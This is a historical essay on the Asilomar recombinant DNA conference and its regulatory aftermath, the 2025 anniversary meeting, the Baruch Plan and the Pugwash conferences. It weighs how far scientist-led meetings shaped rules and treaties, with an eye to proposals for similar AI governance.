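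The pause also did not cover business. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg knew about the application before the conference and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most of the scientists at Asilomar probably didn't know about the application.

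### The meeting and its scheme

Berg and colleagues counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. That leaves fewer scientists than the 150 most accounts give. Berg took suggestions but settled the final list himself. He and the other organisers wanted people who were doing or planning the research, or who knew about its hazards. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended.

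David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened the meeting by warning that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Some, including James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, thought research should simply continue. Berg later wrote that the debate turned when somebody suggested rating each type of experiment by its risk and setting the precautions to match. The organisers drafted a statement on the third evening. The next morning the participants argued over each section, amended it and voted by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions.

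The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of *containment*, meaning the measures that keep modified organisms inside the laboratory.

| Level | Intended for experiments that | Main precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | have well-understood and very small hazards | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
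| Low | create new organisms that are probably no more harmful than the originals | No sucking up liquids by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | might well produce something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves; low air pressure, so that air flows into the room and not out; weakened bacteria |
| High | could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

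Suppose a biologist wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria. The DNA might contain a hidden virus that could infect people, so the work required moderate containment and bacteria that could not easily survive outside the laboratory. The same experiment with frog DNA required only low containment, because frog DNA was less likely to contain such a virus. The biologist could also use low containment for a purified piece of monkey DNA with a known function, if it seemed harmless.

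The meeting's most inventive idea was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Walls and filters fail when people are careless, but these bacteria would be much less dangerous even if they escaped. The participants expected such strains to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", and several met in their free time to design them.

The scientists at Asilomar judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all with the equipment of the day. These included copying DNA from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They called all their risk ratings provisional and expected to raise or lower them as evidence came in. This was probably the best feature of the scheme, because it let them act without first settling how dangerous the technique was.

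### How advice became rules

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the conference. They kept the four levels, renamed P1 to P4, and added three grades of biological safety for the bacteria. The middle grade required that only about one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines, even though they were not law. Every institution receiving NIH funds had to comply, and still must (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

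Scientists didn't always follow the NIH rules. In early 1977, Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified to copy the rat insulin gene. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but continued working with the resulting bacteria for about a month, and destroyed them only later. The university investigated after rumours spread and a reporter called. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Control over funding gave scientists a reason to obey, but nobody routinely checked whether they did.

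On the evening the NIH published its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA research in the city. He had learned from a local newspaper that Harvard planned a laboratory at P3, the second-highest containment level, in one of the country's most densely populated cities. Harvard had advertised an earlier public meeting in the small ads without mentioning recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that Vellucci changed the question from how researchers should manage a laboratory hazard, which had been the approach at Asilomar, to how to protect public health, over which Massachusetts cities already had broad legal powers.

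The city council suspended the research for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor. During the autumn the board met in public twice a week, and scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their plans. The board decided to allow the research on stricter terms than the NIH had set. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines compulsory, banned P4 work and set up a city biohazards committee. Baltimore wrote to MIT's provost, "We need to be cloning now," and complained that he could not do research that the NIH allowed.

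In the same year, members of Congress proposed bills that would have made the guidelines national law and extended them to companies, but none passed. Cohen was among the scientists who campaigned against such laws. Cambridge did pass a law, contrary to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the federal, state or local proposals of the 1970s became law. Several other cities also wrote their own rules.

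### Private companies

Because Congress had not acted, federal law did not require companies that took no federal money to follow the guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall say that these companies complied voluntarily, and some certainly took the guidelines into account. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, wanted bacteria to make human insulin, but copying the natural gene would have required a P4 laboratory. The rules pushed the company towards a safer method, which was to build an artificial gene from chemicals. An artificial gene could not contain a hidden virus, so the strictest rules did not apply to it.

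Others looked for towns that were less likely to regulate them. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville because it expected Berkeley to regulate the work. When Emeryville regulated it too, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce the rules.

Companies in Cambridge had to follow the city's rules. In 1980 Biogen chose a site there and wrote to the city. The letter led officials to discover that they had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance a year after passing it, and Biogen helped to write the replacement. Because the company was about to spend millions of dollars on the building, it wanted a permit that did not come up for full review every year, and it accepted inspections and health monitoring in return. In June 1982 a technician poured five gallons of modified *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president had to take samples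 from the sewers and answer officials' questions.

This matters because companies soon did nearly all the work, with Scheffler putting their share of the technique's use at 95% or more. The conference's recommendations therefore reached most later users through voluntary compliance or local law. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Strict local law did not drive the industry away, and it may have helped by making clear what companies had to do, though Biogen chose Cambridge mainly for its universities.

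### Other countries

Britain began its own review before Asilomar, setting up a working party under the biologist Eric Ashby on 27 July 1974, the day after the letter appeared in *Science*. The working party reported in January 1975 that suitable containment could control the hazards. A second British report in 1976 led to a national advisory group, which included laboratory staff and members of the public and judged experiments case by case. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, note that the British standards for buildings and equipment were stricter than the American ones.

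Elsewhere in western Europe, the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, did much of the coordination. Its advisers recommended the American guidelines in February 1976 and later left each country to choose between the American and British versions. France and West Germany drafted their own. Similar rules spread without a treaty, largely because the scientists already worked together and many of EMBO's advisers also sat on national committees.

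Rivalry was part of this from the start, and it later helped to loosen the rules. Charles Weissmann, a Swiss member of EMBO's council, recalled that a colleague suspected the Americans of getting the first results and then using the pause to shut everyone else out. In 1977 French regulators approved an experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory, while the United States still required the stricter P4. EMBO's secretary, John Tooze, pressed the NIH to relax its rules at a public hearing that December. A month later, American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that copying virus DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. The NIH accepted most of their advice in December 1978 and shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

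The virologists seem to have been right, so competition did no obvious damage. But countries would have felt the same pressure if the danger had been real, since each feared losing scientists and discoveries to the others.

### What counts as success if the danger was small?

EMBO tested the danger directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into plasmids and measuring how well the result infected mouse cells. None of the combinations was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less infectious. EMBO's advisers could cite these results by February 1980, more than a year after the NIH had relaxed its rules. Until then, regulators had relied on expert opinion and on growing confidence in the safety of the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Imperiale and Casadevall, who admire Asilomar, say the fears voiced there were "greatly overstated".

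The later safety record is therefore poor evidence that the precautions worked. If the experiments were nearly harmless, there would have been few accidents under almost any rules. The San Francisco breach did no known harm, but a similar breach involving a dangerous organism might have.

It is fairer to judge the biologists by what they knew in 1975, and on that basis they chose well on the whole. They took a possible disaster seriously, let most research continue and made their rules easy to change. Some scientists lost months of work because of this caution, and a new European laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment unit that was soon obsolete. But a seven-month pause was a small sacrifice for protection against a danger that nobody could yet measure.

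Berg thought the technique's later success may owe much to this early caution. According to the National Library of Medicine, the scientists' efforts also did much to calm public fears. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, remembered the years after Asilomar for angry hearings, lawsuits and "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety". Both accounts could be right. The scientists alarmed people who had never heard of their work by announcing that it might be dangerous, and the precautions may have reassured the same people later. In 1981, a city official in Somerville, next to Cambridge, asked biologists how his residents were supposed to feel about something that had frightened the experts.

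### What the scientists left out

On the first day, Baltimore told the participants that they would not discuss two subjects, the genetic alteration of human beings and biological weapons. He called the technique possibly the most potent one available for biological warfare, but said the meeting was "not designed to deal with that question". One of the meeting's working groups had just proposed a treaty to ban genetically altered microbes for military use, but the organisers left the proposal out of the statement they put to the vote.

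One defence of the omission is that diplomats were already dealing with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The convention didn't stop the Soviet programme, and Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in that programme. A sentence in the biologists' statement would hardly have stopped a government that was prepared to break a treaty, so the omission probably made little practical difference. But it shows that the conference dealt only with accidents by well-meaning people.

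Asilomar's omission of human genetics had more effect on public debate. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how attention moved between 1975 and 1977 from the ethics of altering people to laboratory safety and who should regulate it. Scientists returned to the ethical question decades later, and it became urgent in 2018, when gene-edited babies were born in China.

The guest list, like the agenda, was narrow. Nobody came from China or the global South, and Bossu (2025) notes in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* that there were no philosophers or social scientists. The organisers considered but decided against inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would control genetic engineering and who would benefit from it. Signer belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing group that sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation.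 Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said that most people read the letter and threw it away. Jonathan King, a member of the group, had his own doubts about it taking part, because he thought that sending a single critic to a meeting of 150 scientists would have been "a set-up".

Cobb writes that the scientists accepted rules partly because they feared that the federal government would impose harsher ones. This makes Asilomar a doubtful example of self-regulation, even if the rules were good, because the threat of law helped make it work.

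In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser go further, calling the biologists' self-policing "a small part of a much larger process" and giving much of the credit to the months of public argument in places like Cambridge. They are right that scientists never decided alone, but "small" understates the conference's role. By their own account, its recommendations formed the core of the NIH guidelines, which Cambridge then made compulsory and added to. The scientists supplied most of the technical content of the later rules, which funders and city councils enforced.

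### The 2025 meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary conference, *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*. The organisers tried to correct the faults of the 1975 conference. They invited social scientists, activists, artists, Indigenous representatives and participants from China, and reserved about a fifth of the places for younger researchers. They put biological weapons on the programme, along with artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of modified organisms into the environment.

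Small groups of participants spent three months writing recommendations, which the organisers called "entreaties", and published any that at least 10% of attendees endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 reached this threshold. With 300 attendees, a recommendation needed only 30 endorsements and could qualify even if the other 270 people opposed it. The participants did not agree on a joint statement, whereas in 1975 nearly everyone in the room supported the main conclusion.

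Abugu (2025), a young scientist who attended the 2025 meeting, valued the range of people and the disagreement more than any consensus. Bossu wonders whether the lack of a joint statement was an admission of failure, and objects that nobody proposed a moratorium or questioned whether some of the technologies should exist. Cobb points out that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could settle, whereas the 2025 meeting took on far more. He adds that participants in 2025 hardly discussed some important subjects, such as human genetic engineering and experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had excluded nothing.

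The comparison suggests that critics and admirers are both responding to the meeting's narrowness. The biologists of 1975 could agree in four days because they were similar people answering one narrow question. A wider meeting is fairer to the people who will live with the results, but it is much less likely to produce rules that people can apply right away.

### Did scientists write the rules first?

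Chehadé cites Asilomar as proof that scientists should write the rules first, with companies and then governments following. What happened in the United States fits the first step well. Biologists warned of the risks before any official did, and they had their scheme ready sixteen months before the NIH guidelines.

The rest fits badly. The scientists involved government before the conference. Their letter of July 1974 asked the NIH to write guidelines, and two federal bodies paid for the meeting. University researchers who depended on public grants adopted the framework first, when many companies in the field did not yet exist. Some companies later followed the guidelines by choice, but Cambridge made compliance mandatory.

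Britain's experience counts against Chehadé's view that governments are too slow. The Ashby working party, which answered to Britain's public research councils, finished its report a month before the Asilomar meeting began. Its members were also experts, and Brenner both advised it and helped organise Asilomar. Scientists can evidently write good rules quickly whether they call the meeting themselves or a public body appoints them. In both countries they could expect a public funder to take up their advice, which Chehadé's account leaves out.

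## What did the Pugwash conferences achieve?

The physicists at Pugwash could act only through governments, unlike the biologists at Asilomar. They probably helped persuade Soviet leaders to limit missile defences in 1972, and they gave the test-ban negotiators of the early 1960s a useful technical idea. Admirers also credit them with the treaties on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

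### The plan that failed

Nuclear scientists first tried something far more ambitious than a series of meetings. In March 1946 the US government published a report named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal but largely written by Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers. It proposed that a United Nations agency should own the world's uranium mines, run every plant that made material for bombs, and supply countries with fuel for their power stations. Plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector who visits a national plant has to guess what its owner intends. If the agency alone could lawfully run such plants, finding any other would be sufficient warning, without the need to judge its owner's intentions.

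Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He had already changed the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift penalties for any country that broke the rules, and wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them.

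Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project, while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. Soviet diplomats demanded that the Americans disarm first. The two sides haggled until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, had far weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

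Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this period for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical schemes can win broad support when people fear for their survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also found that secrecy probably did harm and that officials improvised more than they followed a strategy. According to extracts from the paper in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the scientists' organisations used their new prestige to promote the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which helped it gain support in the press and in government.

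The plan therefore had the backing of scientists, many officials and much of the American public, but it gave Stalin no reason to trust it. In August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might well have refused the plan even without Baruch's changes. Plans to put military aviation under international control had also failed, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) notes in a review of Zaidi's book on both technologies, although more modest oversight of each came later.

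### From a manifesto to a meeting

Soviet and Western scientists had almost no contact before Stalin died in March 1953. A year later, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific gave them an urgent subject to discuss. The explosion was much larger than its designers expected, and radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone. The crew fell ill and one man died.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in London, had worked on the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. He analysed dust from the 1954 US hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll and worked out that the bomb had produced far more radioactive fallout than the US authorities admitted. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001), he describes telling the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who decided to ask eminent scientists to sign a joint warning. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before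 he died in April 1955.

Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, nine of whom had won Nobel prizes, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and called on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert it. Russell wanted signatories from the political left and right, but only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, lived in a communist country.

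Russell and Rotblat planned to hold the meeting in India, where the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had offered to host it. They cancelled this plan after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising in late 1956. They then accepted an earlier offer from the American industrialist Cyrus Eaton to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, the Canadian village where he was born. The 22 scientists met there in July 1957. Rotblat thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants broadly agreed on the dangers and set up a committee of five to arrange more meetings. Rotblat attributed this to their training and to the fact that about 70% were physicists, who already knew and trusted one another's research.

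### How the meetings worked

The founders wanted to influence governments, keep scientists in contact and educate the public, aims that called for different kinds of meeting. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked British and American colleagues which kind they preferred. Few wanted large gatherings that would issue resolutions to the world. Most wanted either medium-sized meetings where scientists could clarify their own thinking, or small ones that would try to influence governments on immediate political problems. Pugwash held both kinds, which became its annual conferences and its workshops.

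The sessions were private, so participants could try out an idea or admit a weakness in their own government's position without the press reporting it. They spoke only for themselves, so they could also discuss proposals that no diplomat had permission to raise. A government could then study the reaction to a proposal without having made it. After the sessions, the organisers published a short statement of findings and sent it to heads of government.

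These ideas could affect policy only if participants took them back to their governments. The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent some of its best members, including Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm, whom Soviet leaders respected. The American link to government was largely through Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, attended the first conference. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) shows that by about 1960 Doty also belonged to a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control whose participants included Jerome Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger. A year later Wiesner was President Kennedy's science adviser and Bundy his national security adviser.

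### Independent in name

Historians who have studied the national Pugwash groups doubt Rotblat's frequent claim that participants represented "nobody but ourselves". *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) introduces research on six countries. The Chinese and Czechoslovak governments chose participants for their political reliability, gave them instructions, and questioned them when they came home.

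The Americans were freer but not wholly independent. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that members of the US group sometimes kept in close touch with the White House, partly because this made them more credible to foreign colleagues. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers from pursuing separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

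The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat thought this would discredit Pugwash in the West and persuaded the committee to refuse. Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Rotblat is the only source for this story, but it suggests that a Soviet delegate acting under instructions could still help preserve Pugwash as a means of communication between the two sides.

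Western governments were suspicious of Pugwash for years. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a critical analysis of it, and British officials regarded Russell and Rotblat as troublesome outsiders. Eaton made matters worse. He was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, enjoyed publicity, and in September 1960 spoke to reporters of "his" Pugwash conference. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes how the American members then broke with him publicly to protect their reputations. In doing so they gave up their most generous donor and an efficient secretariat, which had handled nearly 1,000 pages of material at one conference.

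Money was short from then on. According to Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), the American group thought it needed $50,000 in 1963, and in most years it had about half that. Even a small chance of influencing a nuclear treaty would have been well worth the money.

The participants also disagreed. American and Soviet members came to accept that arms control should start from deterrence, the idea that each side keeps the peace by being able to destroy the other. Japanese members, from the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, objected because they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In the mid-1960s, some participants sharply criticized the United States over the Vietnam War.

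Government supervision weakened the scientists' claim to independence, but it probably helped them to be heard. A minister was more likely to see a report by an official's trusted adviser than a resolution by outsiders. Kraft and colleagues find that governments came to value Pugwash during the 1960s, as more senior policymakers took part. By 1967 Rotblat was describing it as a place to air ideas before governments took them up officially.

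### The test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. They could detect most explosions in the air from far away, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant seismometer. The Americans and British wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet government suspected that inspectors would be spies. It maintained that instruments outside its borders were enough, according to ADST (2016), an organisation that records the memories of American diplomats.

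To get round this, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in 1962 proposed placing seismometers in sealed boxes inside each country, where they would record ground movements without foreign staff. British Pugwash (2025) calls this the "black box" idea. Tampering with a sealed box would leave signs, and an instrument close to the source could distinguish explosions from earthquakes more reliably than one thousands of kilometres away.

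Khrushchev took up the proposal within months, writing to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks on a complete ban stalled.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* attributes the exclusion of underground tests to American opponents of a ban, who exaggerated how well the Soviet Union could muffle explosions in deep caverns, and to the Soviet government's deep suspicion of American demands. The sealed boxes were meant to detect underground tests, so the treaty did not need them.

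Other forces were also pushing towards a treaty. Fear of fallout had made atmospheric testing unpopular around the world. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes the treaty as a hasty arrangement made after it. Pugwash was not the only unofficial channel. The historian Allen Pietrobon (2016) has shown that the magazine editor Norman Cousins twice visited Khrushchev on Kennedy's behalf in 1962 and 1963.

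Pugwash may have helped less directly by giving scientists an early place to compare what they knew about fallout. According to the literature review that Karnofsky summarises, people closely involved in the negotiations directly credited the conferences. Their testimony deserves some weight, though people tend to remember the meetings they attended as important. There is good evidence that Pugwash scientists put a serious proposal in front of two heads of government, but only weak evidence that the treaty depended on it.

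The idea survived the negotiations, and in 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who arranged this on the Soviet side, had attended Pugwash conferences and advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev later told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons.

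### The treaty on missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best case for Pugwash's influence. It limited missiles that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Each side could defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile base. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

American scientists who favoured limits on missile defences had two arguments, which an example can illustrate. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, a surprise attack would destroy 80% of the victim's warheads, and neither country has any defences. The victim could still fire back 200 warheads, so neither side would dare to attack. If each country had a defence that could stop 200 warheads, whoever struck first would escape retaliation, so in a crisis both would have a reason to strike before the other did.

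The second argument was that defences would probably speed up the arms race in the years before any crisis. To be sure of landing 200 warheads after a surprise attack, each country would now need 400 to survive the attack, and would therefore have to start with 2,000. Extra warheads were cheaper to build than defences, so countries were likely to build more of them.

Many Soviet scientists and officials were at first unconvinced by the argument for limiting missile defences. Soviet military planners still hoped to strike first if they saw an attack coming, and defences would help stop any missiles the enemy had left. When American leaders urged limits on defences at a summit in June 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. His government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty five years later.

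Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, gives Pugwash much of the credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argues that American scientists convinced influential Soviet colleagues, who then convinced their leaders. Physics Today's review calls the book's general argument powerful and notes that institutions in both countries were inclined to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs". *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Rani Martin, 2022) examines each step of the argument.

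There is good evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case. Later that year, after more informal meetings, two Americans who knew him found him much more sympathetic. The main conferences alone would probably not have been enough, but they created the personal ties that made the smaller meetings possible. Pugwash spread an idea that the Americans had brought with them.

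Soviet scientists could also have read these arguments in American journals, and a few unusually independent scientists changed their views that way. But American authors wrote about American interests. In conversation, people the Soviet scientists had come to trust could explain why limits would serve the Soviet Union too and answer objections over several years.

It is harder to show that the scientists then changed their leaders' minds, though they had the opportunity. Some had personal or institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to Kosygin and to the commission that dealt with arms control. The leadership noticed when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference in 1967. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller American–Soviet study group that had grown out of Pugwash. One regular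 Soviet participant worked for the KGB, the security service, and may have reported directly to the Soviet leadership.

Hardly any documents record what the scientists told Soviet leaders. Evangelista used Soviet archives, but they held less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of an interview with him, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Soviet officials began to use the Americans' reasoning when discussing missile defence, but they could have learned it from the scientists or from American officials, or might have repeated it simply to make the negotiations easier.

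Soviet leaders had other reasons to agree. Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms control agreement, and they may have concluded that missile defences would not work. If so, they gave up very little and might have signed even if no Soviet scientist had ever been to Pugwash. Martin thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's view that some of their advisers were still optimistic about the technology and the scientists' warnings were decisive. She rates the evidence for influence on the government as weak but positive, yet calls the case a "proof of concept" for very large effects. "Proof of concept" is too generous if there is an even chance that the treaty would have happened anyway.

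The treaty was part of the two countries' first bilateral agreement to limit nuclear arms, and it made later agreements easier to negotiate. But the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither side had been close to building a defence that could stop a full attack. Martin concludes that the treaty did little directly to slow the arms race. The scientists could not have known this when they began to argue for limits in the early 1960s, because both governments were then working hard on missile defence.

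### Biological weapons

Pugwash devoted its fifth conference, in August 1959, to biological and chemical warfare, and in 1964 it set up a study group on biological weapons. States agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) credits Pugwash, and Rotblat in particular, with helping in the negotiations.

Governments made the decisive moves towards a treaty on biological weapons. Britain proposed a separate treaty in the late 1960s, after diplomats had for years negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme, largely because his advisers thought such weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971.

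Pugwash had kept experts talking about the subject for a decade before the convention, and some of them advised their governments. It therefore probably had some influence, but there is no evidence as specific as the sealed boxes or the Soviet delegate who changed his mind. The convention also has no inspection system, and the secret Soviet programme shows how badly it needed one. A sustained effort by scientists might have been most useful on inspection.

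### The contact with Hanoi

In 1967 Pugwash briefly served as a channel between the United States and North Vietnam, which were at war. At a meeting in Paris that June, participants discussed how to start talks between the two governments. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and State Department adviser, attended. Herbert Marcovitch, a French biologist in the group, was a friend of Raymond Aubrac, who had once had the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh to stay at his house.

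Marcovitch and Aubrac flew to Hanoi in July and met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong. They reported that talks could begin if the bombing of North Vietnam stopped. The US government replied through Kissinger that it would stop the bombing if this led promptly to productive discussions. But American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily just before this reply arrived, and the North Vietnamese refused to let the two Frenchmen return. The exchange ended in October without an agreement.

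Underwood fairly credits Pugwash with helping to establish links between the two countries. Its part is clearer here than in any of the treaties, because two private citizens carried messages that both governments answered. President Johnson made the American offer public that September, and it remained the basis of his policy. By the time formal talks began in Paris in May 1968, a huge North Vietnamese and Viet Cong offensive had turned much of American opinion against the war, and Johnson had cut back the bombing and decided not to run for re-election. Those events explain the talks much better than the failed exchange does.

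### Did Pugwash lay the foundations of non-proliferation?

Chehadé argues for a Pugwash of AI scientists partly on the grounds that the original conferences laid the foundations for the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Under the main one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. British Pugwash writes that the conferences have been "widely credited" with laying the foundations for this and several other treaties. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) makes the claim in almost the same words, so the two should count as one source.

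Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, made an earlier version of this claim in September 1972, in a report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on fifteen years of Pugwash. The report listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the NPT and the treaties on testing, biological weapons and missile defence. As an insider, he knew what Soviet officials had discussed. But Evangelista and colleagues point out that he wrote the report to justify continued government support, which gave him a strong reason to make the list long.

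The NPT came mainly from governments rather than from the Pugwash conferences. Ireland first proposed such a treaty at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and the Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. China's first nuclear test in 1964 made the problem more urgent. The two superpowers then spent years negotiating the text and submitted identical drafts in August 1967.

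In a history included in AI Safety Fundamentals, Rosenthal and Stern trace the inspections back even further, to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which included a plan for early warning if a country diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA, which carries out the inspections, grew from a proposal President Eisenhower made in 1953. Its founding statute came into force in the same month as the first Pugwash conference.

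Even sympathetic accounts give Pugwash less credit for the NPT than Chehadé does. Underwood leaves the treaty out of his summary of Pugwash's achievements, and Karnofsky names the treaties of 1963 and 1972 as the ones historians most associate with the conferences. Pugwash scientists surely discussed proliferation and may have helped some governments accept the NPT. But they did not "lay the foundations" for it, because its main ideas came from diplomats and from a report written eleven years before Pugwash began.

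### The Nobel Peace Prize

Pugwash and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their "efforts to diminish the part played by ...". Such efforts can deserve a prize whether or not they succeed. The Norwegian Nobel Committee also had reasons to choose 1995, which was fifty years after Hiroshima and forty after the Russell–Einstein Manifesto.

The Nobel committee awarded Pugwash the Peace Prize four years before Evangelista published his archival study, and most of the research on national groups came even later. The committee therefore knew less about Pugwash's effect on Soviet policy than historians do now, and historians still disagree about it. Kissinger and Gorbachev both acknowledged the value of the conferences. Their statements are better evidence than the prize because both men had seen from the inside how their governments made decisions, but neither could know what would have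 happened without Pugwash.

### The conditions for influence

Pugwash had the most effect where few governments had to agree. The ABM Treaty needed the agreement of only two governments and the test ban three, although other countries later joined the ban. France and China, which were developing their own weapons, refused to sign the ban, and both later tested in the atmosphere. Scientists who had convinced people in Moscow and Washington had no comparable influence in Paris or Beijing.

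They also needed access to decision-makers. A small group around Brezhnev settled Soviet policy on missile defence, and its members respected the country's leading scientists. Evangelista notes that American scientists had to compete with many other groups for their government's attention. Martin suspects that unofficial talks achieve much less when participants lack such access.

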